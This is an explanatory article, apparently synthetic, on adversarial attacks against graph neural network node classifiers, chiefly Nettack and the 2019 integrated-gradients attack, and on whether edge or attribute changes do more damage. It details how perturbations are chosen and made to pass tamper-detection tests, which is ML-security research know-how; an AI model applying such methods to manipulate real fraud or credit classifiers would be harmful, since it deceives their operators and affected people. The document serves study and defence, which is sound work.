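# Attacks on node attributes in graph neural networks, and how they compare with attacks on edges

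## How graph neural networks use attributes and edges, and how attacks on them are measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for linked data, such as papers that cite one another or accounts that follow one another. It computes a representation of each node by combining the node's attributes with those of its neighbors, and this representation is often used to classify the node. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the data that makes the model misclassify a node. Because a GNN uses both attributes and links, an attacker can change either.

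The people who run a classifier have the most reason to know whether an attacker does more harm by changing a few words in a record or a few links, because they have to decide what to check. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections to customers with high credit. A lender worried about that should verify relationships, but if applicants mostly lie on the form, the lender should verify the form instead. The question also matters to bystanders. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) describes a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to force a wrong prediction about another account.

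In early experiments, changing edges was a stronger attack than changing node attributes. But the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that many attacks assume the freedom to rewrite arbitrary edges, which a real attacker may not have.

### From a citation network to a prediction

In a citation network, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation and each attribute is a word from a fixed dictionary. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each of the $N$ papers, with a 1 where a citation joins two papers and a 0 elsewhere. The attribute matrix $X$ has a row for each paper and a column for each of the $D$ words. In the simplest version, $X_{ui}$ is 1 if paper $u$ contains word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The pair $(A, X)$ is an attributed graph.

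Node classification here means predicting each paper's topic when only a few papers have labels. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labeled papers per topic, or 0.3% of the nodes in their largest citation network. Training uses the attributes and links of every paper, including the unlabeled ones whose topics the model must later predict.

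Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard GNN in the attack experiments. With two layers it reads

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Multiplying $X$ by $\hat{A}$ replaces each paper's row of words with a weighted average over the paper and its neighbors. The trained matrix $W^{(0)}$ combines the word columns into a smaller number of hidden features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second $\hat{A}$ averages over neighbors again, and $W^{(1)}$ produces one score per class. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, so $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. The edges are used in both layers, through $\hat{A}$, but the attributes are an input only to the first.

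The matrix $\hat{A}$ is $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so that its own attributes count, and the diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of links, including the self-link. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) writes out the average for each node. A node with $d_i$ neighbors gives its own row weight $1/(d_i+1)$ and neighbor $j$'s row weight $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, so neighbors with more links count for less. For example, if a node has three neighbors with 1, 3 and 15 links, its own row gets weight 0.25 and the neighbors' rows get about 0.35, 0.25 and 0.13.

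This averaging helps because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class and similar attributes. A paper on neural networks mostly cites other papers on neural networks, so the words in neighboring papers are further evidence of its topic. Some graphs lack homophily, and in those a link is much weaker evidence of a node's class.

### The linear form

Wu and colleagues suspected that the averaging does most of the work in a GCN and that the ReLU between layers does little. They removed it and got comparable accuracy on many tasks. Without the ReLU the two weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $W$, which leaves

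$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2XW\right).$$

Zügner and colleagues had used the same simplification a year earlier, because it makes the effect of a change easy to calculate. Before the softmax, the score of class $c$ for node $v$ is

$$\sum_u [\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\sum_i X_{ui}W_{ic}.$$

The inner sum adds up the evidence for class $c$ in node $u$'s words. The outer sum weights each node by its position relative to $v$, and gives zero weight to nodes more than two links away. Adding word $i$ to paper $u$ shifts the score by exactly $[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}W_{ic}$, whatever else the paper contains. For many changes at once, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) gives the total effect of an attribute change $\Delta X$ in a two-layer linear model as $\hat{A}^2\Delta XW$. An edge change leaves the inner sums unchanged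 but alters several of the outer sum's weights at once, because a new link raises the degree of both nodes it joins and so rescales their existing links.

For the paper with three neighbors, suppose that no two of the neighbors cite each other. In $\hat{A}^2$, the paper's own words get weight 0.27, the words of the neighbor with no other links get almost the same weight, and the words of the neighbor with 15 links get 0.04. An attacker who cannot edit the paper itself could therefore do nearly as well by editing the neighbor with no other links. Editing the neighbor with 15 links would have about a seventh of the effect.

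### Kinds of attack

An attribute attack, which many papers call a feature attack, changes $X$ but not $A$. A structure attack adds or removes edges and does not change $X$. A combined attack may do both. Node injection adds nodes whose attributes and edges the attacker chooses, and leaves the existing nodes' attributes unchanged.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the model has been trained on clean data, and the model's parameters stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model trains on the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning is the more realistic test for node classification, because the nodes awaiting a prediction are already part of the training graph. Poisoning is also harder to plan, because the attacker would have to retrain the model to know exactly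 what a change would do, and there are far too many possible changes to try them all.

A direct attack edits the target node's own attributes or links. An indirect attack, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, changes only other nodes. To make an ordinary image classifier mislabel a photo at test time, an attacker has to alter that photo. A GNN can also be attacked indirectly, partly because of homophily. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that the network effects that support classification also make indirect attacks possible. Their paper introduced Metattack, which tries to lower the model's accuracy on the whole graph, whereas earlier attacks aimed at single targets.

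Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the trained parameters, the data and the labels, which Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, call a strong and often unrealistic assumption. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, though in the scheme of Jin and colleagues they can still read the graph and query the model for its outputs. A gray-box attacker has the data and the training labels but cannot see inside the model. This attacker trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, finds the changes that damage it most, and makes those changes to the real data. The linear GCN above is the surrogate in both the 2018 attack and Metattack. The attack works only if changes that fool the surrogate also fool the real model, which may have a different design. To include this uncertainty in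 their tests, Ngo and colleagues use one surrogate per attack, whatever model is under attack.

### Budgets

An attacker who could rewrite the whole graph could produce any prediction at all, so every experiment sets a budget. Zügner and colleagues put one limit $\Delta$ on the changes to attributes and edges together:

$$\sum_u\sum_i|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta,$$

where $X'$ and $A'$ are the matrices after the attack and the condition $u<v$ counts each undirected edge once. When all entries are 0 or 1, every change adds exactly 1 to the total, so the budget is a count of changed entries. Mathematicians call this count the $\ell_0$ norm of the change. Under this rule one word costs as much as one link. That is a convention, and any comparison that uses it inherits it.

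A single limit on total changes would also let the attacker make all of them on one node. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) therefore uses two limits for binary attributes: $Q$ changes across all the nodes that can affect the target, and $q$ changes on any one of them. With $Q=12$ and $q=3$, an attacker needs at least four nodes to use all 12 changes.

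Counting changed entries works badly for continuous attributes, such as prices or measurements, because a single entry can change by any amount. The usual limit for these attributes is on the size of the changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one entry, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ lets every entry change at once, provided that none changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Work on ordinary neural networks often keeps $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. The same paper explains that this limit is useless for word records because a 0 can only become a 1. Any $\varepsilon$ below 1 therefore forbids all changes, and $\varepsilon=1$ lets the attacker rewrite every record completely.

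Mafi and colleagues use a third measure for continuous attributes, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. On 0/1 data, its square equals the number of flips. The two budgets are not quite interchangeable, however, because when entries may take any value, the attacker can spread a budget of ten flips across every word of every paper as tiny changes that nobody could produce by editing a text.

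Comparisons between attribute and edge attacks depend heavily on the choice of budget. Limits of five words and five links at least both count changes. If the attribute limit is instead 0.05 on every attribute, the two budgets have no common unit, and either attack can appear stronger depending on where the experimenter sets the limits. A small budget also does not guarantee that a change will go unnoticed. Jin and colleagues consider the $\ell_0$ limit insufficient for this because people cannot judge by eye whether someone has altered a graph, as they can with a picture.

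### Measures of damage

The classification margin of a node is the model's score for the true class minus its best score for any other class. If $g(v)_c$ is the score of class $c$ for node $v$, and $y$ is the true class, then

$$M_v = g(v)_y-\max_{c\neq y}g(v)_c.$$

If a model gives a node probability 0.6 for its true class and 0.3 for the most likely other class, the margin is 0.3. If an attack changes these to 0.4 and 0.5, the margin drops to −0.1 and the model misclassifies the node. The margin also drops when an attack weakens a prediction without changing the predicted class.

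The misclassification rate counts only overturned predictions, and papers compute it over different sets of nodes. For Metattack, it is one minus the accuracy on all unlabeled nodes. A GCN also makes mistakes on clean data, so only the increase over the clean rate measures the attack's effect. Ngo and colleagues start from target nodes that the model classifies correctly, so each later error counts as a success for the attacker. Some papers instead report the share of targets that the model still classifies correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

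The choice of targets can distort either measure. Most studies follow the 2018 procedure, which selects 40 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. Ngo and colleagues object that this leaves out many high-degree nodes, whose predictions are more stable because they have more neighbors, and so makes attacks look stronger than they are. They use 50 targets, adding the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest, and cutting the random ones to ten. They average results over five splits of the data, with three runs on each.

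### The datasets

Four graphs come up often. Cora-ML and CiteSeer are networks of scientific papers, PubMed is a network of papers on diabetes, and PolBlogs is a network of links between American political blogs, each either liberal or conservative. The figures below are from the Metattack paper. Except for PubMed's, they describe only the largest connected component, the biggest part of the graph in which every node can reach every other. The last column gives the misclassification rate, before any attack, of a GCN trained with labels for a tenth of the nodes.

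| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Attributes per node | Classes | Clean error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 16.6% |
| CiteSeer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 | 28.5% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 13.8% |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 | 6.4% |

Other papers give larger numbers for the same graphs because they keep the disconnected parts. For example, Cora-ML has 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges in *Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs* (2017), and Kipf and Welling's CiteSeer has 3,327 nodes. Cora is a separate dataset, with 2,708 papers and a dictionary of 1,433 words, but researchers confuse it with Cora-ML. Zügner and colleagues label some of their Cora-ML results "Cora", and *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) lists the 2,708-paper graph among the datasets from Zügner and colleagues' study.

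The papers also disagree about whether the attributes are binary. All of them treat CiteSeer's as binary, with each attribute recording whether a word is in the paper. For Cora-ML, the 2018 paper describes binary attributes that mark the words in each abstract, while Mafi and colleagues treat them as continuous. They also treat PubMed's attributes as continuous, though *Complex Network Effects* describes them as binary. Preprocessing can also change binary attributes. Kipf and Welling rescale each paper's row before training, which turns the ones into fractions. A count of changed words is a natural budget only if the attributes are binary, so CiteSeer is the safest of the four datasets for comparing words with links.

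One new link is a far larger share of a node's neighborhood in CiteSeer, where a paper has between three and four links on average, than in PolBlogs, where a blog has about 27. An attacker who modifies a single Cora-ML paper has about as many possible word changes as link changes, with 2,879 words to add or delete and 2,809 other papers to link or unlink.

PolBlogs has no node attributes. A GCN can still run on it if the identity matrix replaces $X$, but the matrix only identifies each node. Structure attacks still work on PolBlogs, but attribute attacks have nothing to change, so a comparison of the two has to use the citation networks.

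## Nettack (2018): the first comparison of attribute and edge changes

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack for their 2018 study. To make a GCN misclassify one target paper, it can change words, links or both, up to a limit on the total number of changes. Changing a word counts as much toward that limit as changing a link, so the same experiment could show which kind of change does more damage.

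The attacker may manipulate only certain nodes, called attacker nodes. A word change must be to an attacker node's own attributes, while an edge change needs an attacker node at only one end. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. For the influencer attacks, Zügner and colleagues instead gave the attacker control of five randomly chosen neighbors of the target.

Nettack plans all its changes on the linear surrogate. Only when the budget is gone does the real model train on the result.

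### Scoring words and edges

Nettack measures its progress with the surrogate loss. For a target $v$ whose original class is $c_{\text{old}}$, this is

$$L=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}[\hat{A}^2XW]_{vc}-[\hat{A}^2XW]_{vc_{\text{old}}},$$

which is the classification margin with its sign reversed, taken before the softmax. When it rises above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

At each step, Nettack lists every word change and edge change that the rules allow and computes the loss each would produce. It makes the best change, then repeats this on the altered graph until the budget runs out. This is a greedy search, so it can miss a pair of changes that work well only together. Checking combinations would be much slower, because a direct attack on a Cora-ML paper has about 5,700 possible changes, which make about 16 million pairs and 30 billion sets of three.

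For a word, the calculation is short. If $c$ is the wrong class with the highest score at the moment, adding word $i$ to paper $u$ raises the loss by

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\,(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}}).$$

The factor on the left is the weight of paper $u$ in the target's prediction, and the bracket is how much more the word counts for the wrong class than for the original one. Suppose a word has weight 0.5 for the wrong class and −0.3 for the original class, so the bracket is 0.8. In the earlier example, the target has three neighbors and its own words have a weight of 0.27, so adding the word to the target raises the loss by about 0.21. Adding it to the neighbor with 15 links raises the loss by only 0.03. If the bracket is negative, the attacker can raise the loss by deleting the word from a paper that contains it.

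This score is exact because the surrogate is linear in $X$, unless the change pushes another wrong class above $c$, in which case the true loss is higher. Computing the score takes one multiplication per word.

An edge is harder to score, because it changes the weights in $\hat{A}^2$. For two different papers $v$ and $u$, the weight is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}\left(\frac{a_{vu}}{d_v+1}+\frac{a_{vu}}{d_u+1}+\sum_k\frac{a_{vk}a_{ku}}{d_k+1}\right),$$

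where $a_{vu}$ is their entry in $A$ and the sum runs over the neighbors they share. A new link changes every term that contains the degree of either paper it joins. Recomputing the whole matrix for thousands of candidate edges would be impractical. Zügner and colleagues instead derived an update that subtracts the few terms that mention the two papers and adds their new values. Each entry then takes a constant amount of time, and only entries within two links of the target matter.

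For example, suppose the target with three neighbors gains a link to a paper that previously had one link and shares no neighbors with the target. The new paper's weight rises from 0 to 0.14. The weight of the neighbor with no other links falls from 0.27 to 0.22, that of the neighbor with three links falls from 0.13 to 0.10, and the target's own weight barely changes. The added edge brings in all the new paper's words and reduces the weight of the old neighbors, which is roughly why changing an edge usually affects a prediction more than changing a word.

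Many attacks avoid computing exact scores by using the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each entry. For words, the gradient gives the exact effect. For edges it can mislead, because an edge is either present or absent and cannot change by a tiny amount. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the true change in loss for entries of $A$ and found that the two often disagreed, sometimes even in sign. Ranking both kinds of change by gradient would therefore have put edges at a disadvantage, a problem Nettack avoids by using exact scores.

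### Two tests for suspicious changes

Besides setting a budget, Nettack requires each change to pass a test, because an attacker could stay within the budget and still make changes that look odd. It uses one test for edges and another for words.

The edge test looks at how many links papers have. In many networks the share of nodes with $x$ links falls off roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. The test fits one exponent $\alpha$ to the original graph, another to the altered graph and a third to the two pooled together. It then computes

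$$\Lambda=2\left(\ell_{\text{separate}}-\ell_{\text{pooled}}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the fitted law explains the link counts. A value near zero means that one exponent explains both graphs about as well as two, and Nettack accepts an edge change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004.

That threshold is very strict. Statistical tests normally use a significance level of 0.05, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty. Zügner and colleagues set the level at 0.95 because, they argue, someone looking for tampering would rather have false alarms than miss an attack. At that level, the test would flag 95% of pairs of graphs that came from the same distribution. Without the constraint, the link counts drifted further from the original pattern as the attack went on.

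For words, a similar test on overall frequencies would miss an obvious problem: two words that have never appeared together could suddenly do so, with almost no effect on how common either word is. Nettack therefore checks which words have appeared together before. Deleting a word always passes, since it creates no new combination. To add word $i$ to a paper whose original words are $S_u$, the attacker needs a high enough value of

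$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{k_j}.$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in some paper of the original data, and $k_j$ is the number of different words that $j$ occurs with. The formula gives the probability of landing on word $i$ after picking a random word from the paper and then moving to a random word that occurs with it. The threshold is half the highest value any word could reach for that paper.

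Dividing by $k_j$ makes rare words count for more. Suppose a paper has three words that have appeared with 10, 20 and 1,000 others. Their contributions, before dividing by three, are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001, so the threshold is half their sum, 0.0755. A new word that has appeared only with the rarest of the three scores 0.1 and passes, while one that has appeared only with the other two scores 0.051 and fails, because appearing with a very common word is little evidence that the new word belongs in the paper.

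Zügner and colleagues listed the ten words that the attack changed most often in each class of Cora-ML, with and without the test. Without it, the words included "david" for papers on neural networks and "chemical" for papers on probabilistic models, though neither had ever occurred in that class. With the test, the words for neural-network papers included "probabilistic", "probability", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which already appeared in at least 25 of those papers. A reader would be much less likely to question these words. However, "driven" is on both lists for theory papers, and the list for probabilistic models with the test includes "reported", which had occurred only once in that class.

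The attribute test requires a word to fit the content of the paper, while the edge test only requires a link to fit the graph's overall pattern of link counts, so a link between two papers with nothing in common can pass. This difference may have made attribute changes look less effective than they would under equal rules. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) reports a different result. Its attacker adds new nodes and has much more freedom over their words, and the attack was significantly weaker when it chose only the edges and left the attributes random. The paper similarly attributes the contrast with Nettack to the rule that existing nodes' attributes may change only slightly.

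### The comparison itself

Zügner and colleagues split Cora-ML at random five times, each time labeling 20% of the papers. They used half of the labeled papers for training and half to decide when to stop training. In each split they attacked 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly, chosen as described earlier. They ran Nettack with both word and edge changes, with word changes only, and with edge changes only, and tracked the average surrogate loss as the number of changes grew.

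Edge changes raised the loss more than word changes did. The full attack, which could use both, was the strongest and needed about three changes to cause a misclassification. That is small but not negligible, since an average Cora-ML paper has between five and six links. Adding links to random papers of other classes did much worse than any informed choice of changes.

Part of the combined attack's advantage comes from the set-up, because an attacker who may change both words and edges can always ignore the words. With a perfect search, the combined attack could therefore never do worse than edges alone. Nettack chooses the highest-scoring change at each step, so the two curves would have been identical if that change had always been an edge. They differed, so at some steps a word change scored higher than any available edge change. The advantage did not carry over to Metattack, which a year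 later did worse with both kinds of change than with edges alone.

The evidence that changing edges is more effective than changing words is narrower than its later reputation suggests. It comes from one dataset and a linear model with fixed weights, and the paper's text gives no number for the difference.

### What happened on real models

Zügner and colleagues then got their best-known results by training other models on the attacked graphs. The attack budget was the target's number of links plus two. The table gives the share of targets that each model still classified correctly. CLN, or Column Network, is another model that combines information from neighbors. DeepWalk learns a representation of each node from random walks along the links and does not use attributes.

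| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | GCN, CiteSeer | GCN, PolBlogs | CLN, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Gradient attack, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Random edges | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The clean figures are below 1 because the targets had to be classified correctly by the surrogate, not by the model under test. On Cora-ML, the direct attack lowered the GCN's figure from 0.90 to 0.01, which shows that changes planned on the surrogate also work on a retrained, nonlinear model. A direct attacker who saw only the tenth of the graph nearest the target still succeeded often, while an influencer attacker needed to see about three quarters of it.

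These results don't separate the effect of changing words from the effect of changing edges. The GCN and CLN results on the citation networks come from the full attack, which could change both. Only edge changes could affect DeepWalk, or any model on PolBlogs, which has no attributes, so those columns show that edge changes alone can ruin a model's predictions. No column measures the effect of changing only words on a retrained GCN.

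The budget was also generous. It allowed as many changes as the target has links, plus two, so a direct attacker could delete every link and add two new ones. Targets with more links therefore got larger budgets, which matters when comparing the paper's results by number of links. The attack cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.05 even among targets with at least 100 links, but it was allowed at least 102 changes for each of them.

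### How later papers repeated the finding

*Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by other authors on models that classify whole graphs, also found that edge changes did more harm than attribute changes. This held on two datasets, AIDS and BZR, and changing both edges and attributes did the most harm. However, the experiment limited attribute changes to 0.05 and edge changes to a percentage of the edges. These limits are in different units, so a looser attribute limit or a tighter edge limit could have changed the ranking.

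*NetFense* (2021) supports the claim with theory instead. It takes a simplified GCN, flips one attribute or one edge, and compares how the predictions change. Flipping an attribute alters one input, while flipping an edge alters which nodes lie within two links of each other and the weights between them. The paper concludes that edges matter more because their effect is wider. The argument establishes the wider effect, but not that every edge is stronger than every word at a given target. Nettack's combined attack sometimes selected a word change over an edge change.

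Papers that cite the finding as background tend to state it more strongly. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2022) credit Nettack with showing that an attacker must change an average of 100 attributes to match an attack that changes five edges. The text of the 2018 conference paper doesn't contain this ratio, and in its tests on retrained models, the budget would have allowed 100 changes only for a target with at least 98 links. A ratio of 20 to 1 would be a striking result, and it needs a better source than that text. Wang and colleagues use it to explain why their own attack changes only edges and why they consider an earlier black-box attack on attributes less effective.

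Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *CoG*, propose a defense that trains one model mainly on attributes and another mainly on links. They write that Nettack, Metattack and RL-S2V all suggest that edge attacks are more effective than attribute attacks. But RL-S2V, a 2018 attack that uses reinforcement learning to pick edges, never changes attributes, as Zügner and colleagues pointed out at the time, so it cannot be evidence about which is stronger. *CoG* also gives separate reasons for thinking attributes are hard to attack. They are often sparse, which makes changes easier to detect, and they have to stay consistent with one another. For example, an attacker who edits a user's birthday on a social network must also change the user's age.

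In *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023) state that attribute attacks are "significantly less effective", citing a different source, a 2019 study by Huijun Wu and colleagues that used integrated gradients. For this reason, they design and test their defense against edge attacks only.

A modest result thus limited what researchers tested. If attribute attacks are weak, researchers have little reason to run them or defend against them, and without new experiments the original comparison goes unchallenged.

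### Nettack in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 compares Nettack with six other attacks across 453,461 training runs, most of them spent on tuning the models. Nettack is still the strongest overall on the three citation networks, with an average rank of 1.64 out of seven. On graphs without homophily, its average rank falls to 5.48, second from last. On one of these graphs, a network of Wikipedia pages called Squirrel, a single Nettack change at test time made a GCN misclassify 1.9% of targets, compared with 62.4% for a simpler gradient attack called FGA.

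Targets with many links also resist attack much better than the 2018 results imply. On the citation networks, with no defense in place, the misclassification rates for high-degree targets were 5% to 28%. Ngo and colleagues fairly attribute the difference to how earlier studies chose targets, but the budget also explains much of it. Their attacks are allowed one to five changes regardless of how many links the target has, while the 2018 budget grew with every link.

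The original study tested CLN and DeepWalk as well as the GCN, as their own table of earlier evaluations shows, so they are wrong to say it tested only one model. They are right that it gave no standard deviations and did not publish its data splits. Nettack was also among the attacks that were too slow to complete the full evaluation within the 120-hour limit on a graph of 169,343 papers.

The benchmark includes attribute attacks in an appendix. Ngo and colleagues ran "feature-attack" variants of five attacks, including Nettack, against undefended models on the three citation networks. The table compares Nettack's main results, which are for edge changes, with those of its attribute variant. Each figure is the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after one change.

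| Dataset | Edges, evasion | Attribute variant, evasion | Edges, poisoning | Attribute variant, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29.6 | 29.3 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| CiteSeer | 28.1 | 25.1 | 36.4 | 34.1 |
| PubMed | 33.7 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 34.9 |

The differences are small compared with the spread between runs, which is typically three to seven percentage points. If the figures are taken at face value, one attribute change does as much damage as one edge change, which would contradict the 2018 comparison on the same kind of data.

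However, the appendix does not specify whether the attribute variants left the edges unchanged. The benchmark defines its budget as Nettack does, counting attribute and edge changes in a single total, so a variant that could change both would fit the definition. The scores are also suspiciously close. For a GCN on Cora, the attribute versions of all five attacks score within two and a half points of their edge versions, although changing a word affects the model very differently from changing a link. Until someone repeats the runs with the edges explicitly fixed, the table is weak evidence that the gap has closed. Ngo and colleagues read the similarity as a reason to concentrate on edges, and leave a closer study of attribute attacks to future work.

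## The integrated-gradients study (2019): why one edge moves a prediction more than one attribute

Alchihabi and colleagues took their evidence that attribute attacks are weak from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019). (This is a different Wu from the one whose group removed the ReLU from the GCN.) The paper introduces an attack that can change words, links or both, explains why changing a link affects a prediction more than changing a word, and derives a defense from that explanation.

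### Gradients on data that can only be 0 or 1

Nettack avoids gradients because they can misestimate the effect of changing a link. In a nonlinear model they can also misestimate the effect of changing a word, since the slope at 0 may be quite different from the slope further along the jump to 1. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU. Its slope at 0 is 0 by the usual convention, so the gradient predicts no effect from raising the input, but going from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. A gradient can also point toward raising an entry that is already at its maximum of 1.

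Their remedy is the integrated gradient, which other researchers had devised in 2017 to work out which parts of an input a neural network relies on. It averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ is the position along the path. In practice, the attacker averages the slope at evenly spaced points along the path. Suppose a unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, which is 0 until $x$ passes 0.5. The slope at $x=0$ is 0, but raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5. With 20 points along the path, the slope is 0 at the first ten and 1 at the last ten, so the mean is 0.5, which matches the actual change in output.

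The path runs between the current matrix and a baseline of zeros for deletions, or a matrix of ones for additions. All the entries change together along the path, so an entry's score only approximates the effect of flipping that entry alone. The matrix of ones is also an odd reference point, since it represents a graph in which every paper cites every other. Wu and colleagues checked the scores on one target by removing edges one at a time and recording the true change in the prediction. With 20 points along the path, the integrated gradients largely matched the true changes, while plain gradients marked almost every edge as important.

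The attack scores every possible word change and link change and sorts each kind into its own list. It compares the top of each list, makes the more damaging change, moves down that list, and repeats until it reaches a limit on the total number of changes. (As printed, the pseudocode flips the word whenever the link has the larger score, which works only if a lower score means more damage.) Unlike Nettack, it computes the scores once, before making any changes, so it does not account for one added link reducing the effect of the next.

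*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) criticizes the method for having to score every pair of nodes, with several gradient calculations for each. A graph of 2,708 papers has about 3.7 million pairs. Scoring them all takes a lot of computation in an attack on the whole graph, but a direct attack on one paper only has to consider its 2,707 possible links.

Wu and colleagues tested a version called IG-JSMA, which uses integrated gradients of the predicted class's score. JSMA is the same attack with plain gradients, and FGSM uses plain gradients of the training loss. After each attack they retrained the GCN. On 100 random targets, JSMA left 4% correctly classified on the dataset they call Cora-ML and 6% on CiteSeer, while IG-JSMA left none and 1%. The better gradients helped, but the plain ones had left little room for improvement. (Their "Cora-ML" has 2,708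 papers and 1,433 words, which are the figures for Cora.)

### The claim that attribute changes fail

Wu and colleagues report that changing edges was more effective than changing attributes under all four attacks they tried (FGSM, JSMA, Nettack and IG-JSMA). They add that changing only attributes generally failed to alter the target's predicted class. This goes further than the 2018 comparison, which measured a surrogate model's loss.

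Yet no table gives the attribute-only results, so a reader cannot tell how many words the attacker could change, how many targets kept their class or how far their margins fell. The failure would mean something very different under a limit of five words than under a limit of 100. The agreement between attacks is still some evidence that links matter more, because FGSM and JSMA rely on plain gradients, which are less reliable for links than for words, and changing links was still more effective.

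In one detailed example, Wu and colleagues let Nettack change both words and links to attack node 200, a paper with three links. Nettack removed the link to node 1582, which shared some words with node 200, and added links to nodes 1762 and 350, which shared none. It changed no words. This was only one target, and the rules restricted word changes more tightly than link changes, so the example doesn't show that changing a word is never the better choice. In the 2018 experiment, Nettack did sometimes choose to change words.

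The finding soon became a standard premise. According to the documentation of *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defenses, one observation behind the 2019 defense was that attackers usually prefer adding edges to removing them or modifying features. However, attackers' choices depend partly on which changes the rules of the attack permit.

### What a link brings into the average

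Wu and colleagues explain the difference by how a GCN averages the attributes of neighboring nodes. Adding or removing a link adds or removes all of a neighbor's attributes, so it can shift every dimension of the average. Changing one word in a paper shifts only one dimension, and averaging with the other papers makes that shift smaller.

Suppose a model classifies a paper by taking the plain average of its score and the scores of its three neighbors, and changes its prediction if the average falls below zero. Each paper contains ten words, and each word adds 0.1 toward the correct class, so all four papers score +1.0 and their average is +1.0.

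An attacker who adds one contrary word, worth −0.1, to the target lowers its score to 0.9. The average of 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 is 0.975, a fall of 0.025. If the attacker instead links the target to a paper that scores −1.0, the average of the five scores is 0.6, a fall of 0.4, which is 16 times as large.

To flip the prediction, the attacker needs 41 such words or five such links. Each extra link does less than the one before. The five links lower the average by 0.40, 0.27, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.11, while every word lowers it by 0.025, so one link replaces about eight words on average. An attacker with a budget of five could therefore succeed with links but would lower the average by only 0.125 with words, which is consistent with the failures that Wu and colleagues describe. Deleting a link would not help here, because the remaining papers would still average +1.0.

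Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, measured how often changing a single link changes a prediction on real data. They trained a two-layer GCN, kept its parameters fixed, and tried every possible change to one link of each node. Adding one link could change the predicted class of 79.57% of nodes on Cora and 84.66% on CiteSeer. Deleting one could do so for only about 14% of nodes on either dataset, and adding a link could also change the prediction for all of those nodes.

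Real links are thus often much stronger than those in the example. There, a single added link would flip the prediction if the new paper scored below −4, and an attacker can search thousands of papers for an extreme score. A GCN also gives a neighbor with few links more than an equal share of the average. On Cora, one added link flipped the prediction for a node with 12 neighbors, even though every node within two links of it belonged to the same class as the node itself.

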